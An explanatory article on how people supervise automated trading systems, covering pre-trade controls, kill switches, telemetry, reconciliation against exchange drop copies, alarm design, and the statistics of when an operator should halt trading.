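# Human oversight of automated trading systems

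## What does an automated trading system's operator do when nothing is wrong?

An automated trading system is software that places, changes and cancels orders in a financial market without a person approving each one. Banks, pension funds, hedge funds and specialist trading firms use such systems to trade shares, futures, currencies and bonds. The person who supervises a running system is its operator. Operators can stop the system, but on most days they have no reason to.

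The job is fairly young. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a paper from the futures industry's trade body, includes a short history of trading. Forty years ago traders shouted prices at each other on exchange floors, in the 1990s they clicked on screens, and automated systems followed in the 2000s. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, describes professional trading without computer algorithms as an exception. Traders still have a role, but it has changed. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015), by financial supervisors from ten countries and the EU, describes traders who adjust how aggressively an algorithm trades, within certain limits, while the algorithm generates the orders.

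### One order, from decision to fill

Suppose a pension fund uses an automated system to buy 500,000 shares in a manufacturer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the detailed European rulebook for firms that trade this way, separates investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which generate and submit the orders. Here, the investment decision algorithm produces a parent order for all 500,000 shares. Sending the whole order to the exchange at once would probably push the price up, so the execution algorithm splits it into child orders, perhaps a thousand orders of 500 shares through the day.

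A person can see the parent order on a screen before any of it leaves the firm, and can hold it or switch the strategy off. There is no better place to catch a wrong quantity, because an extra zero is easy to see in the parent order, but once that order is split into child orders, the error becomes nine thousand additional orders that each look ordinary. ESMA applies similar reasoning to automatic checks. If a firm checks only the child orders, every one can pass while the total breaches its limit, so ESMA expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total. Checking the running total guards against an execution algorithm stuck in a loop.

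Each child order then goes through the firm's pre-trade controls, which automatically check things like price, size, value and the number of messages sent. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade on their own account, and reports that many ran these checks on an internal server so that an order in breach could not leave the firm's own gateway. The checks run too fast for anyone to follow, and the operator mostly sees rejections and warnings.

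Orders that pass the gateway also face limits set by others. FIA recommends a maximum order size at the trader, the broker and the exchange because each guards against a different risk. The trader's limit reflects how much risk the firm will accept, the broker's reflects its review of that customer, and the exchange's is meant to keep out orders big enough to distort the price. Staff at the broker or the exchange can also cut off a customer whose orders look wrong.

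At the exchange, a matching engine pairs the child order with an opposing one. If it finds none at an acceptable price, the order rests in the order book, where the operator can still cancel it. FIA wants exchanges to offer a separate tool for viewing and cancelling orders in case the firm's trading system fails. Many firms can also rely on cancel-on-disconnect, an exchange service that tries to cancel a session's resting orders when its connection drops. After a major network failure at the firm, this may be the only automated way left to cancel orders. FIA still wants the service to be optional, because cancelling orders at a bad moment can add to a firm's risk.

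A fill is a completed trade, and nobody at the firm can reverse it. The operator can stop the remaining child orders or sell the unwanted shares. The firm can also ask the exchange to review the trade, but error policies mainly concern prices out of line with the market, so they are little help to someone who bought too much at a fair price. The fill appears in the operator's telemetry, the live measurements that the system and its surroundings send back. A useful part of this telemetry is the drop copy, the trading venue's own near-immediate report of the firm's activity there.

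### The controls along the way

Accounts of these systems repeatedly describe the same five controls. The examples below use the same purchase as before, with invented limits.

| Control | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Stops an order, and the trader cannot override it | The firm allows 2,000 shares per child order. The algorithm produces one for 50,000 and the gateway rejects it. |
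| Soft block | Produces a warning that the trader can override | The desk's warning level for a parent order is 400,000 shares. The trader has to enter the quantity again before the order goes ahead. |
| Alert | Asks a person to look, while trading continues | The algorithm has bought half the shares by 10 a.m., on a schedule that runs to the close. A message appears on the operator's screen. |
| Suspension | Halts one order or strategy until someone releases it | The algorithm repeats a buying cycle 20 times, the firm's maximum. The system disables it until a named person turns it back on. |
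| Kill function | Cancels all of a system's unexecuted orders at once | The algorithm keeps buying past 500,000 shares. The operator makes one decision and every resting order comes off the exchange. |

In ESMA's view, a limit that a trader or trading desk can override is not a hard block, whatever the firm calls it, and traders must not get round a hard block by splitting the rejected order into smaller ones. The European Commission allows a firm to send a blocked order for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, once the risk function has verified the order and a designated individual has authorised it.

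The controls also differ in how much they need from people. Hard blocks and suspensions work without anyone present. An alert has no effect until somebody reads it, and a kill function usually requires a human decision, which FIA describes as qualitative and a last resort. In a published answer on the European rule, ESMA says a single decision by the firm should be enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. A faulty algorithm can still send new orders after the old ones are cancelled, so a kill switch as FIA defines it typically blocks new orders too. Neither cancelling orders nor blocking new ones reverses a completed trade, so the firm keeps whatever it has already bought.

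### Approving, watching, or leaving the system alone

A human in the loop must release each order before it goes to market, while a human on the loop watches orders already under way and can stop them. A system can also run with no one watching live, as when a hobbyist leaves a script trading a personal account overnight with automatic limits as the only protection. Firms under the European rules cannot do this, because they must monitor their algorithmic trading in real time whenever they are sending orders.

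Operators have moved from approving orders to watching them largely because orders are too numerous and too fast to approve one by one. If a parent order is split into a thousand child orders over an eight-and-a-half-hour session, one goes out about every 31 seconds. A trader who took ten seconds to approve each would spend a third of the session on that one parent order, before counting price changes or cancellations. Individual approval is unworkable for a firm that continuously quotes prices to buy and sell. The Senior Supervisors Group puts high-speed trading at millisecond or microsecond speeds, so a quote held for one second for approval would often be out of date when it reached the market.

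Some firms still have a trader authorise orders, singly or in batches. ESMA expects some of these firms to argue that they are therefore not trading algorithmically, but it rejects the argument because an algorithm has still set the price, timing or quantity. A trader may also approve a parent order (in the loop) and then only monitor the many child orders it is split into (on the loop).

When an operator watches orders instead of approving them, a bad order can reach the market before anyone sees it. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, drew on 189 interviews with market participants and on fieldwork at a trading firm. They describe automated markets as tightly coupled, a term from the study of industrial accidents for systems in which one part's output feeds straight into the next with little slack. Tight coupling leaves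 people little time to intervene, and the speed that made approval impractical also shortens the time in which a watcher can be useful. A better screen seems unlikely to change this, because a system that sends a hundred orders a second sends a thousand in the ten seconds its operator might take to read one message.

### Who shares the watch

The trader in charge of an algorithm works most closely with it and can adjust it within its permitted range, override soft blocks, pause the strategy and, at firms that follow FIA's advice, use the kill function. That trader may also have the strongest reason to keep the strategy running, since it earns nothing while halted.

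The European Commission requires a second person, besides the trader, to monitor the same trading live. This person must come from the risk management function or an independent control function and must not report to the trader. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent enough for the role. Risk staff also help set the limits, and they verify any release of a blocked order. FIA would also let the person responsible for risk operate the kill function. The Senior Supervisors Group goes further and wants risk managers to have the power to delay or decline activity until senior management has considered it.

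Technology support staff monitor connections, message counts and server load. They also install new software, confirm that it runs as designed and restore the old version if it does not. They may well be the first to notice a fault, but ESMA does not count an IT function as an independent control, because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. Compliance staff are slightly less directly involved, but they must always be able to reach whoever holds the kill function, or hold it themselves.

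This division is clear on paper, but the FCA found it less clear in practice at some of its ten firms. The inventory of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them, or nobody had properly documented who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls, and such gaps do no visible harm while nothing is going wrong.

### An ordinary day on watch

Industry guidance and the European rules set out duties but no timetable, and firms arrange the work differently. The duties still fall into a rough order.

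Before the market opens, staff check that the connections to exchanges and data suppliers are up, that opening positions agree with the broker's figures, and that the right version of the software is running. They also load the day's limits for each instrument. FIA wants systems to refuse orders in any instrument that has no size limit, so that forgetting to enter one blocks trading instead of leaving it unlimited. Staff take more care at the start of the day if support staff have changed the software. FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) recommends telling the traders and support staff affected by a change before it begins and again when it is complete. Both groups should then check the result separately, and a substantive change should, where possible, go live under tight limits at first. Some firms in the FCA's review sent small pilot trades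 and scrutinised each one.

Once trading starts, operators mostly monitor orders, fills, positions and losses, along with the health of the underlying system. Machines send signals called heartbeats at regular intervals, and an alert goes off if the signals stop or arrive irregularly. Broader monitoring tools check for unexpected messages, a jump in message counts or a component that has stopped. Software also compares the firm's records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time if they supply the data quickly enough.

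When an alert arrives, the operator looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a scheduled economic announcement that moved the price or a large customer order that accounts for the volume. If the explanation fits, the operator closes the alert and resumes monitoring. Occasionally the operator has to make a small decision, such as whether to release a suspended strategy or ask the risk staff to raise a limit. Even routine changes to settings need some care. FIA's 2015 guide advises disabling the system first if a change made while it runs could have unintended effects.

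When trading runs longer than one person's shift, the outgoing operator has to tell the next one anything they could not easily work out from the screens, such as which strategies are suspended and why, which limits someone has changed, and which alerts are still open. At the close, staff confirm that no unwanted orders remain in the market and that the firm holds the positions it meant to. The Senior Supervisors Group warns that an unexpected failure during the day can leave a firm carrying far more risk overnight than it intended.

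Nothing in this routine requires anyone to stop a live system. The better the automatic controls, the less often anyone will need to, and FIA suggests that adequate pre-trade controls at every level might eventually make the kill switch redundant. That is a sensible aim, but automatic controls deal with errors that somebody foresaw, which leaves the operator with the rest. An operator may correctly close harmless alerts for months, then meet one where the usual explanation is wrong and there are only minutes to notice. Deciding that an alert is not harmless is the main reason for having a person there, but quiet days give almost no practice at it.

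## What do operators watch, and what can their instruments miss?

Operators judge whether an alert is harmless mostly from numbers on a screen, which come from the trading system, the exchange and the network between them. Each number helps operators detect some faults but is nearly useless for others, and several can look normal while a system trades in error.

### The main measurements

| Telemetry | A fault it can reveal | How it can look normal during a fault |
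|---|---|---|
| Order, cancel and reject rates | An algorithm is stuck in a loop, or keeps sending orders that the exchange refuses. | One strategy stops while another doubles its output, so the total does not change. |
| Fills | The firm is trading more than it meant to. | A fill message never reached the firm. |
| Positions | The firm holds shares nobody wanted. | Large orders are open but have not filled yet. |
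| Profit and loss | A strategy keeps trading at bad prices. | The unwanted position is new and the price has barely moved. |
| Exposure from unfilled orders | The firm could breach a limit without sending another order. | Some open orders are missing from the firm's records. |
| Age of market data | An algorithm is working from an old price. | Updates arrive on time but the prices in them are wrong. |
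| Delays and heartbeats | A connection or program has slowed or stopped. | The program still sends heartbeats although its pricing component has frozen. |
| Departure from tested behaviour | A strategy trades in sizes, shares or patterns that nobody tested. | The change is so slow that each day resembles the one before. |

When an algorithm malfunctions, its message rate is usually the first thing to change. An algorithm caught in a loop changes its order rate within seconds, but a firm-wide total can hide this. If ten strategies each send 100 orders a minute, the total is 1,000, and it is still 1,000 after one strategy stops and another doubles its rate. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) favours message limits per share or per 15-minute window over a single daily limit. It also commends firms that count rejected orders as well as repeated ones. A burst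 of rejections may only mean that the exchange has halted a share, but it can also be the first visible sign that an algorithm is sending nonsensical orders.

Trading desks watch profit and loss closely, but it is a poor early warning of runaway buying. Suppose an algorithm wrongly buys 100,000 shares at $50.01 while the screen values them at $50.00. The firm now has an unwanted position of about $5 million and a recorded loss of $1,000, which nobody would notice on a normal day. The serious loss comes later, when the price moves or the firm tries to sell. The recorded loss also depends on the price feed, so it stops updating if the feed freezes.

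Operators need to know how old their market data is. FIA recommends testing incoming data against the time since the last update, the previous price, an average price and the gap between the best bid and offer. If something looks wrong, the system should alert staff and block orders while they investigate. Age alone doesn't show whether the feed has failed, because a rarely traded share can go several minutes without a new price. Operators also need a separate sign that the feed is working, such as price updates for other shares on the same connection.

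Delays are harder to interpret than a lost connection. FIA notes that when message rates are very high, a firm may still be working through old messages when new ones arrive. Its connection is up and its heartbeats are regular, but its market data is increasingly out of date. Firms that rely on cancel-on-disconnect can also misjudge a lost connection. FIA leaves each exchange to decide what counts as a disconnection, and the exchange should cancel only the orders from the session that dropped, so a firm that loses one of its four sessions may still have orders working on the other three.

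The last row of the table requires a record of what the strategy was supposed to do. Many firms in the FCA's 2025 review kept an inventory describing each algorithm's intended behaviour. With a written description, an operator can notice that a strategy meant to end the day with no position has started holding shares overnight. The description helps less with gradual change. ESMA warns that small recalibrations of an AI model can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A monitor that compares each day with the recent past can miss such a change. If a strategy's volume grows by 2% a day, it more than triples in 60 trading days, yet on any one day it is only about 22% above the average of the previous 20 days. Comparing volume with the original test results would show the change.

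### Reconciliation

None of these measurements directly shows whether the system is doing what somebody asked it to do. Reconciliation comes closer by comparing two records that should agree, such as the orders entering a trading system and the orders leaving it. Every child order should trace back to a parent order, and the child fills must never exceed the parent quantity.

Take a parent order for 10,000 shares. By noon the algorithm has sent child orders for 12,000 shares, which looks like too many. But it has cancelled 2,500 of them because the price moved away. Of the other 9,500, the exchange has filled 6,000, and 3,500 are still open. Software can check two sums:

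- Filled, open and cancelled shares should equal the total sent: 6,000 + 3,500 + 2,500 = 12,000.
- Filled and open shares should not exceed the parent order: 6,000 + 3,500 = 9,500, against 10,000.

Now the algorithm orders another 1,000 shares without cancelling anything. The first sum still balances, at 13,000, but the second rises to 10,500. The firm could end up with 500 shares too many, even though no fill so far is wrong. A check on fills alone would raise no alert until the firm bought its 10,001st share.

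This works only if each child order carries its parent's identifier through every system it passes. FIA's *Drop Copy Recommendations* (2013) lists the fields these checks need, including the order's original identifier, the quantity filled so far and the quantity still open. The paper also gives an example of how accurate records can disagree. A trader may enter a spread order, which buys one contract and sells another, as a single order, while the exchange reports it as two trades. Software that only counts orders and trades would report a mismatch. Other mismatches appear briefly because one message arrived before another. FIA therefore recommends notifying traders and support staff when a discrepancy is both persistent and unexplained.

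A major limitation of reconciliation is that it can't detect a wrong quantity in the parent order. The algorithm can execute that order flawlessly, and every sum will still balance.

### Why the monitor needs its own feed

If the message reporting one 500-share fill of the earlier order had never reached the firm, the firm's records at noon would show 5,500 shares filled and 4,000 open, while the exchange's would show 6,000 filled and 3,500 open. Both pairs add up to 9,500, so the firm's own check would pass. The algorithm might later try to buy the 500 shares it still records as unfilled, and the firm would then buy them twice.

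If a trading system fails to record a fill, a position display that reads from the system's database will also be wrong. A second display that reads from the same database will show the same error. Comparing the display with the drop copy, a record of the firm's trades sent by the exchange, exposes the missing fill.

In its 2013 paper, FIA recommends keeping the drop copy's connection, hardware and software as independent as possible from those the firm uses to trade. Reports can then keep arriving if a trading connection fails, when the operator most needs to know which orders have filled. The exchange should also be able to resend any lost reports. FIA suggests that firms repeat their post-trade risk checks on this feed. This protects against bad data in the trading system, but if both checks use the same code, they will share its bugs.

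*Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight* (Flanagan, 2012) quotes Michael Chin, head of the risk-software company Mantara, who also argued that monitoring must sit outside the trading architecture because a cascading failure could otherwise disable both. Chin had an interest in this conclusion because his company sold a hardware kill switch. But FIA's working group, which included trading firms, brokers and exchanges, made a similar recommendation a year later, and the lost fill is a reason for separate monitoring regardless of who recommends it.

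A drop copy has limits too. Some exchanges leave out details that others supply. Each feed covers only one venue, so a firm that trades on eight needs eight feeds and a way to combine them. Orders still queued inside the firm don't appear in any of them. The independent display also needs separate inputs for its calculations, because if it and the main display convert shares into dollars using the same wrong price, both will show the same wrong exposure.

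### What the firm holds and what it could hold

Positions and open orders are easiest to misread when they appear on separate screens. Suppose a firm has a $4 million limit on a share priced at $50. It holds 40,000 shares, worth $2 million, and has open orders to buy another 60,000. The current position is within the limit, but if all the orders fill at that price, the firm will hold $5 million of the stock.

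| | Shares | Value at $50 | Share of the $4 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position now | 40,000 | $2 million | 50% |
| Open buy orders | 60,000 | $3 million | 75% |
| Position if every order fills | 100,000 | $5 million | 125% |

If a firm holds 40,000 shares against a limit of 80,000 and has open buy orders for another 60,000, an operator looking only at the position sees half the limit unused. But the firm has already sent enough orders to breach the limit, and will exceed it once more than 40,000 of the open shares fill, without any further decision or order. Buy orders resting below the market price also tend to fill when the price falls, so the firm may reach its largest position just as that position starts losing money.

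FIA recommends testing position limits against working orders as well as current positions, including orders the market cannot execute immediately. The European Commission requires firms to count every order toward their pre-trade limits as soon as they send it. Firms must also be able to calculate outstanding exposure in real time for the firm as a whole and for each trader and client.

Adding up the orders takes some care. Suppose the same firm also has open orders to sell 30,000 shares. Subtracting those from the open buys gives a possible position of 70,000 shares, worth $3.5 million, which is within the limit. But nothing guarantees that the sell orders will fill. If the price falls, the buys may all fill and the sells may not, and the firm is back at $5 million. A cautious calculation takes the two directions separately. The largest possible long position is the shares held plus all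 open buys, and the smallest is the shares held minus all open sells, here 10,000 shares. (If open sells exceeded the shares held, the second sum would give a short position, meaning that the firm had sold shares it did not own.)

Counting every open order can trigger warnings about trades the firm doesn't expect to make. A firm that wants to buy 10,000 shares may quote for 10,000 on each of six exchanges and cancel the rest when one quote fills. Its open orders then total 60,000 shares. An operator who sees such warnings every day will learn to discount them. I would still show the full figure, since several quotes can fill before the cancellations arrive, but I would put it next to the actual position so that the operator can see where the number comes from.

 

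Exposure figures also depend on the start-of-day position, which FIA points out is hard to establish accurately and quickly when a firm trades through several channels. If the system starts the day with a position that is off by 10,000 shares, every exposure figure for a $50 share will be wrong by $500,000 until somebody corrects the position.

### How a display can mislead

Even correct data can mislead an operator, most obviously when it is displayed late. If a faulty algorithm buys 1,000 shares a second at $50, a display running 30 seconds late understates the position by $1.5 million. The delay may grow as the fault gets worse, because the extra orders and fills give the monitor more messages to process. Each figure should show when it was last updated and change appearance noticeably when that time is too long ago. A clock in the corner of the screen isn't enough, because it can be correct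 while the positions beside it are old.

Another problem is that some monitors don't show limits. An operator who sees a position of $3.8 million then has to remember that the limit is $4 million, and may be watching hundreds of shares with different limits. Knight Capital, a US broker that lost more than $460 million in 2012, had a position monitor that left its users to remember the limits, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Showing the percentage of the limit used is an easy improvement. Some firms in the FCA's 2018 review went further and had dedicated teams with visual and audible alerts at set levels, such as 50% and 80% of a limit. The choice of measurement still matters, because in the example above an alert based on positions would only just have reached its 50% level, while one based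 on exposure would have passed both levels.

Totals can hide large positions. If one strategy is $3 million long and another is $2.9 million short in a different share, the net position is only $100,000, which looks unremarkable on screen even though either strategy could be malfunctioning. The gross position, which adds the two without regard to direction, is $5.9 million. Accounts that collect trades from several sources create a similar problem, because the operator can see that a position is growing but not which system to stop. FIA sees value in combining reports from several trading sessions into one feed, which makes monitoring easier provided the operator can still split the total by strategy and session.

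Firms filter alerts because people can't read them all, but a filter can hide an important one. Suppose a desk hides alerts about orders worth less than $100,000, and a looping algorithm sends 1,000 orders of 100 shares each at $50 a share. The filter hides every alert because each order is worth only $5,000, although the orders total $5 million. A filter that counts repeated small warnings would catch this. ESMA similarly recommends that staff doing real-time monitoring be able to see soft blocks, and that multiple triggers prompt them to look for unusual activity. A crowded pop-up and an alert filter both contributed to Citigroup's erroneous orders in 2022.

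An operator can't tell from a screen with no alerts whether the trading system is healthy or the monitor has crashed, lost its feed or never included a particular strategy. The monitor can send heartbeats to a separate program that raises an alert when they stop, but this only proves that the monitor is running. A better test creates a harmless artificial breach and confirms that the alert reaches the operator's screen. Neither method detects a strategy missing from the monitor's list, which is more likely when AI agents can start strategies themselves. To find a missing strategy, the firm has to compare the monitor's list with a list of everything sending orders, preferably taken from the drop copy.

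### What industrial alarms can teach

Refineries and chemical plants have faced these problems for longer than trading firms. Their operators also watch automated processes that mostly run without help. After an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the blast, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody could have read them properly or worked out which fault had caused the rest. The investigators also criticised the displays, which gave the operators no clear overview of the process, and the way the plant had prioritised its alarms.

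Two documents have shaped practice in these industries since then: *EEMUA 191*, a guide from an association of engineering equipment users, and *ISA-18.2*, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Under the standard, an alarm must require a timely response from the operator. Messages that don't may belong in a log or on a status screen. Designers are meant to write down each alarm's cause, the response, and what happens if nobody responds. They then set its priority by the seriousness of the consequences and the time available. As a rough guide, about 5% of alarms should have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, because priority doesn't help operators choose between alarms if most are marked urgent.

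The standard's usual benchmark for an alarm flood is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Plants try to prevent floods by grouping alarms with a common cause and suppressing those that are meaningless in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has deliberately switched off. Operators can also set aside a nuisance alarm temporarily. The system records this and restores the alarm after a fixed time, so that it isn't left off for years.

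Much of this carries over to trading. If an exchange halts a share and rejects 200 orders, the operator needs one alert with a running count, not 200 messages. A rejection for a different reason should appear separately, because it may be a different fault. The rule that every alert needs a response is also useful. An alert that reads "unusual volume" leaves the operator to work out what to do, while "filled and open orders exceed the parent by 500 shares: suspend the strategy" includes the action. Trading firms also face alert overload. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that at some firms a small number of staff were responsible for a large volume of market-abuse alerts. Those staff investigate possible manipulation, often after the event, and do not control a live system, so the finding is only indirect evidence about operators.

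The numerical benchmarks transfer less well to trading. They come from control rooms where temperatures and pressures often take minutes to become dangerous, and they do not measure how many alerts a trader can handle. The European Commission requires a trading firm's real-time alerts to appear within five seconds of the event, but the same article does not limit how many may reach one person. Five seconds is also a long time for a fast algorithm, and an alert makes sense only where a person has time to act on it. Plants handle fast hazards with automatic shutdown systems that are separate from the ordinary controls and do not wait for an operator. The equivalent in trading is a hard block or a suspension.

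Normal conditions are also less stable in a market than in most plants. A pump's design pressure stays the same from day to day, but a share's normal trading volume can multiply within a minute of a central bank announcement. Hundreds of alerts may then arrive together, nearly all of them harmless, while one comes from a strategy using a price that has stopped updating. Grouping the alerts under "market-wide move" makes the screen easier to read, but if the software groups them only by arrival time, it will hide the alert about the frozen price. Grouping by cause is safer but much harder, because the software has to distinguish a price that moved with the market from one that failed to move.

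## How should the threshold for intervening be set?

An alert appears when a reading crosses a threshold that someone at the firm chose. If the threshold is too low, operators spend their time closing false alarms, and if it is too high, they miss faults or learn of them late. In trading, normal and faulty readings usually overlap, and when they do, no threshold can prevent both errors.

Suppose a strategy sends about 100 orders a minute, with a standard deviation of 10, and a fault raises the average to 135. The standard deviation measures how widely readings scatter around their average. On a bell curve, about two-thirds fall within one standard deviation of it. Software checks the count once a minute through a 390-minute trading day, 252 days a year, which makes 98,280 checks a year.

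| Alert when orders exceed | False alarms a year | Chance that one check misses the fault | Average checks until an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 a minute | about 2,240 | 7% | 1.1 |
| 130 a minute | about 130 | 31% | 1.4 |
| 140 a minute | about 3 | 69% | 3.2 |

The last column matters because most faults persist. If one check misses a fault, the next can catch it a minute later, so the main drawback of a high threshold is often delay. Moving the alert from 130 to 140 removes nearly all the false alarms and delays detection by about two minutes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the firm loses in two minutes and how much a needless stop costs.

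### When stopping pays

Let C be the cost of a needless stop, L the loss that a justified stop avoids, and p the probability that something is wrong, given everything the operator can see. Stopping saves L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p. It pays on average when

pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, and so

**p > C / (C + L)**

If a needless stop costs $50,000 and a justified one saves $5 million, the threshold for stopping is a 50,000 / 5,050,000, or about 1%, probability that something is wrong. An operator who is 95% sure that nothing is wrong should therefore stop the system, because the potential loss is a hundred times the cost of a needless stop.

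Research on weather warnings uses a similar rule, the cost-loss rule, in which people pay for protection whether or not the storm arrives. The threshold is the cost of protection divided by the whole loss it would prevent. Both rules give the same threshold. If every stop costs $50,000 and the whole loss would be $5.05 million, a justified stop saves a net $5 million and the threshold is again about 1%.

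The threshold depends heavily on C, the cost of halting. Halting a single small strategy might cost $5,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%. Halting a firm that has promised clients continuous prices might cost $500,000, which raises it to 9%. L covers only the loss that a stop can still prevent. If $3 million of a $5 million loss has already happened, L is $2 million.

A threshold based on expected loss treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $50,000. That is reasonable for a firm that can absorb a $5 million loss, but a firm that would go bankrupt should stop the system at a lower probability. A firm that counts only its own losses will also set the threshold too high for the market as a whole, because a runaway algorithm can hurt other traders.

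### What a single alarm is worth

Operators rarely know p directly, so when an alarm goes off, they need to work out how often such alarms are right.

Take the same 98,280 checks a year and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That gives about 98 false alarms a year, or roughly two a week. Suppose a real fault occurs once every two years and the alarm always detects it. In an average year there are 98 false alarms and half a real one, so the probability that any given alarm is real is

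0.5 / (98.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.5%

Even an alarm that catches every fault and sounds falsely on only one check in a thousand will be wrong about 199 times out of 200 when it sounds, because faults are so much rarer than checks. The chance of a fault starting at any particular check is about 1 in 197,000. When the alarm sounds, that chance rises about a thousandfold, to roughly 1 in 200.

If only 0.5% of alarms are genuine, half the 1% needed to justify a stop, a firm that stopped on every alarm would spend about $4.9 million a year on needless stops to save an average of $2.5 million. It would break even at 50 false alarms a year.

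Ignoring the alarm would also be a mistake, because a 0.5% chance of saving $5 million is worth about $25,000, far more than a few minutes of an operator's time. The operator should check for a fault before deciding whether to stop the system. Suppose a real fault costs $100,000 a minute. At a probability of 0.5%, each minute of checking costs about $500 on average, while stopping immediately costs almost $50,000 on average because the stop is probably needless. But a two-minute check is useless if the fault would lose the whole $5 million in ten seconds.

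Stopping only part of the trading is sometimes better than investigating for longer. The same 0.5% alarm justifies suspending one strategy at a cost of $5,000, provided that strategy is the source of the danger. FIA encourages firms to build kill switches that can stop individual trading systems. It also describes switches that block orders that would increase risk but allow those that reduce it. Both features lower C, so an operator can act on weaker evidence.

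How much weight an alarm deserves also depends on the day. Suppose one software release in fifty contains a fault that appears on its first day. That day's 390 checks produce an average of 0.39 false alarms and 0.02 real ones, so about 5% of alarms are real, and the operator should stop the system at the first alarm. On an ordinary day, the operator only needs to look into the same alarm. A screen that shows the alarm but not that morning's release omits the more important evidence.

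### Adding a second signal

Now suppose the firm has a second alarm based on different information, such as a mismatch between its own records and the exchange's drop copy. It also detects every fault, and it sounds falsely at 1% of checks. If the two are independent, only about one of the year's 98 false alarms will coincide with a false second alarm. Real faults set off both. The probability of a fault when both sound is

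0.5 / (0.98 + 0.5) ≈ 34%

This is far above 1%, so the operator should stop. At $100,000 a minute, each further minute of looking now costs about $34,000 on average, while stopping immediately costs about $33,000 on average. Looking first is therefore worthwhile only if the operator can settle the matter in under a minute.

The second alarm is ten times less precise than the first, yet it raises the probability that something is wrong from 0.5% to 34%. This works only because the two alarms make mistakes at different times. If a jump in the market sets off both alarms in half of the false cases, there are about 49 false double alarms a year and the probability is only 1.0%, right at the threshold. Two warnings look like confirmation in either case, so a firm needs to count how often its alarms go off together when nothing is wrong.

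Requiring two alarms also means that a fault that triggers only one may continue. If the second alarm catches 80% of faults, the other 20% will get past this check. At $5 million per fault and one fault every two years, the missed faults cost an average of $500,000 a year. A firm can avoid part of that loss by investigating when either alarm sounds and stopping trading when both do.

All of these figures assume that the operator acts on the alarm. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate q, the probability that people take protective action when they receive a warning. The expected cost after a warning becomes

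qC + (1 − q)pL

where C is the cost of acting, whether or not the warning proves right, and L is the whole loss. With p at 34%, C at $50,000 and L at $5 million, the expected cost is $50,000 if the operator always acts. If the operator acts only half the time, it is about $870,000. A sensitive alarm that operators half ignore can therefore do worse than a cruder one that they trust. If one setting detects every fault but prompts action half the time, it stops 50% of faults, while a setting that detects 80% and prompts action 95% of the time stops 76%.

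### Fixed limits and limits that move with the market

The simplest threshold is a fixed number, such as 2,000 shares per order or $4 million in one stock. Everyone can know it in advance, and faulty data can't change it. FIA wants exchanges to keep their limits on message traffic fixed so that firms know what the exchange expects of them. Fixed thresholds can still differ by product or algorithm. FIA gives the example of different maximum order sizes for futures, options and spreads on the same underlying product, and most of the firms in the FCA's 2025 review calibrated their controls to the type of algorithm and asset.

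Fixed limits work less well for prices. Suppose a $50 share's one-minute price changes have a standard deviation of 5 cents, and the firm blocks any order more than 20 cents from the price a minute earlier. That limit is four standard deviations, so normal price changes will hardly ever trigger the block. On a turbulent day the standard deviation rises to 20 cents. If the changes follow a bell curve, about a third now exceed the limit, and the block interferes with ordinary trading.

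A volatility-scaled limit is a multiple of the current standard deviation of price changes, so it widens when the market is turbulent. At four standard deviations, the limit is 20 cents when the standard deviation is 5 cents and 80 cents when it is 20 cents. FIA recommends that exchanges recalculate their price bands regularly, because a band can become too narrow in a stressed market, especially for products that trade rarely, such as some options. If there is no recent trade to base the band on, an exchange may use a theoretical price.

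A runaway algorithm can loosen a limit that scales with volatility. Its orders push the price around, which raises measured volatility and widens the limit, so later orders can go out at even worse prices. A slower volatility estimate reduces the problem but takes longer to adjust to real news. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure the impact of their own orders during the day and use the results to update their pre-trade controls. This could help a firm distinguish its own effect on volatility from other causes.

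A limit on price should usually scale with volatility, because how far prices normally move in a minute depends on the market. Limits on losses and total exposure should stay fixed, since a turbulent market doesn't increase how much the firm can afford to lose. A fixed outer limit on price is also useful because it caps how far the scaled limit can widen.

### Adding up small departures

Both kinds of limit judge each reading by itself. This works for a sudden jump but poorly for a fault that adds 10% to a strategy's order rate, because no single minute looks unusual. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the departures instead. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954, and factories use it to detect small, lasting changes in a process. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the version for detecting a rise:

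**S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)**, with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h

Here x(t) is the latest reading's distance above its normal average, in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k each time makes the total tend to fall while the process is normal. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later fault. Bourazas recommends setting k at half the size of the change the firm wants to detect, which gives the shortest average detection delay for a given frequency of false alarms.

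The strategy described earlier normally sends 100 orders a minute, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose k is 0.5 and h is 5, and a fault adds about ten orders a minute, so that the counts are 112, 104, 116, 109, 95, 118, 113, 121 and 108. The first count is 1.2 standard deviations above normal, so the sum becomes 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. Over the next seven minutes the sum is 0.6, 1.7, 2.1, 1.1, 2.4, 3.2 and 4.8. In the ninth minute it reaches 5.1, which exceeds h and sets off the alarm. A fixed alert at 130 would have missed the fault, because the highest count was 121.

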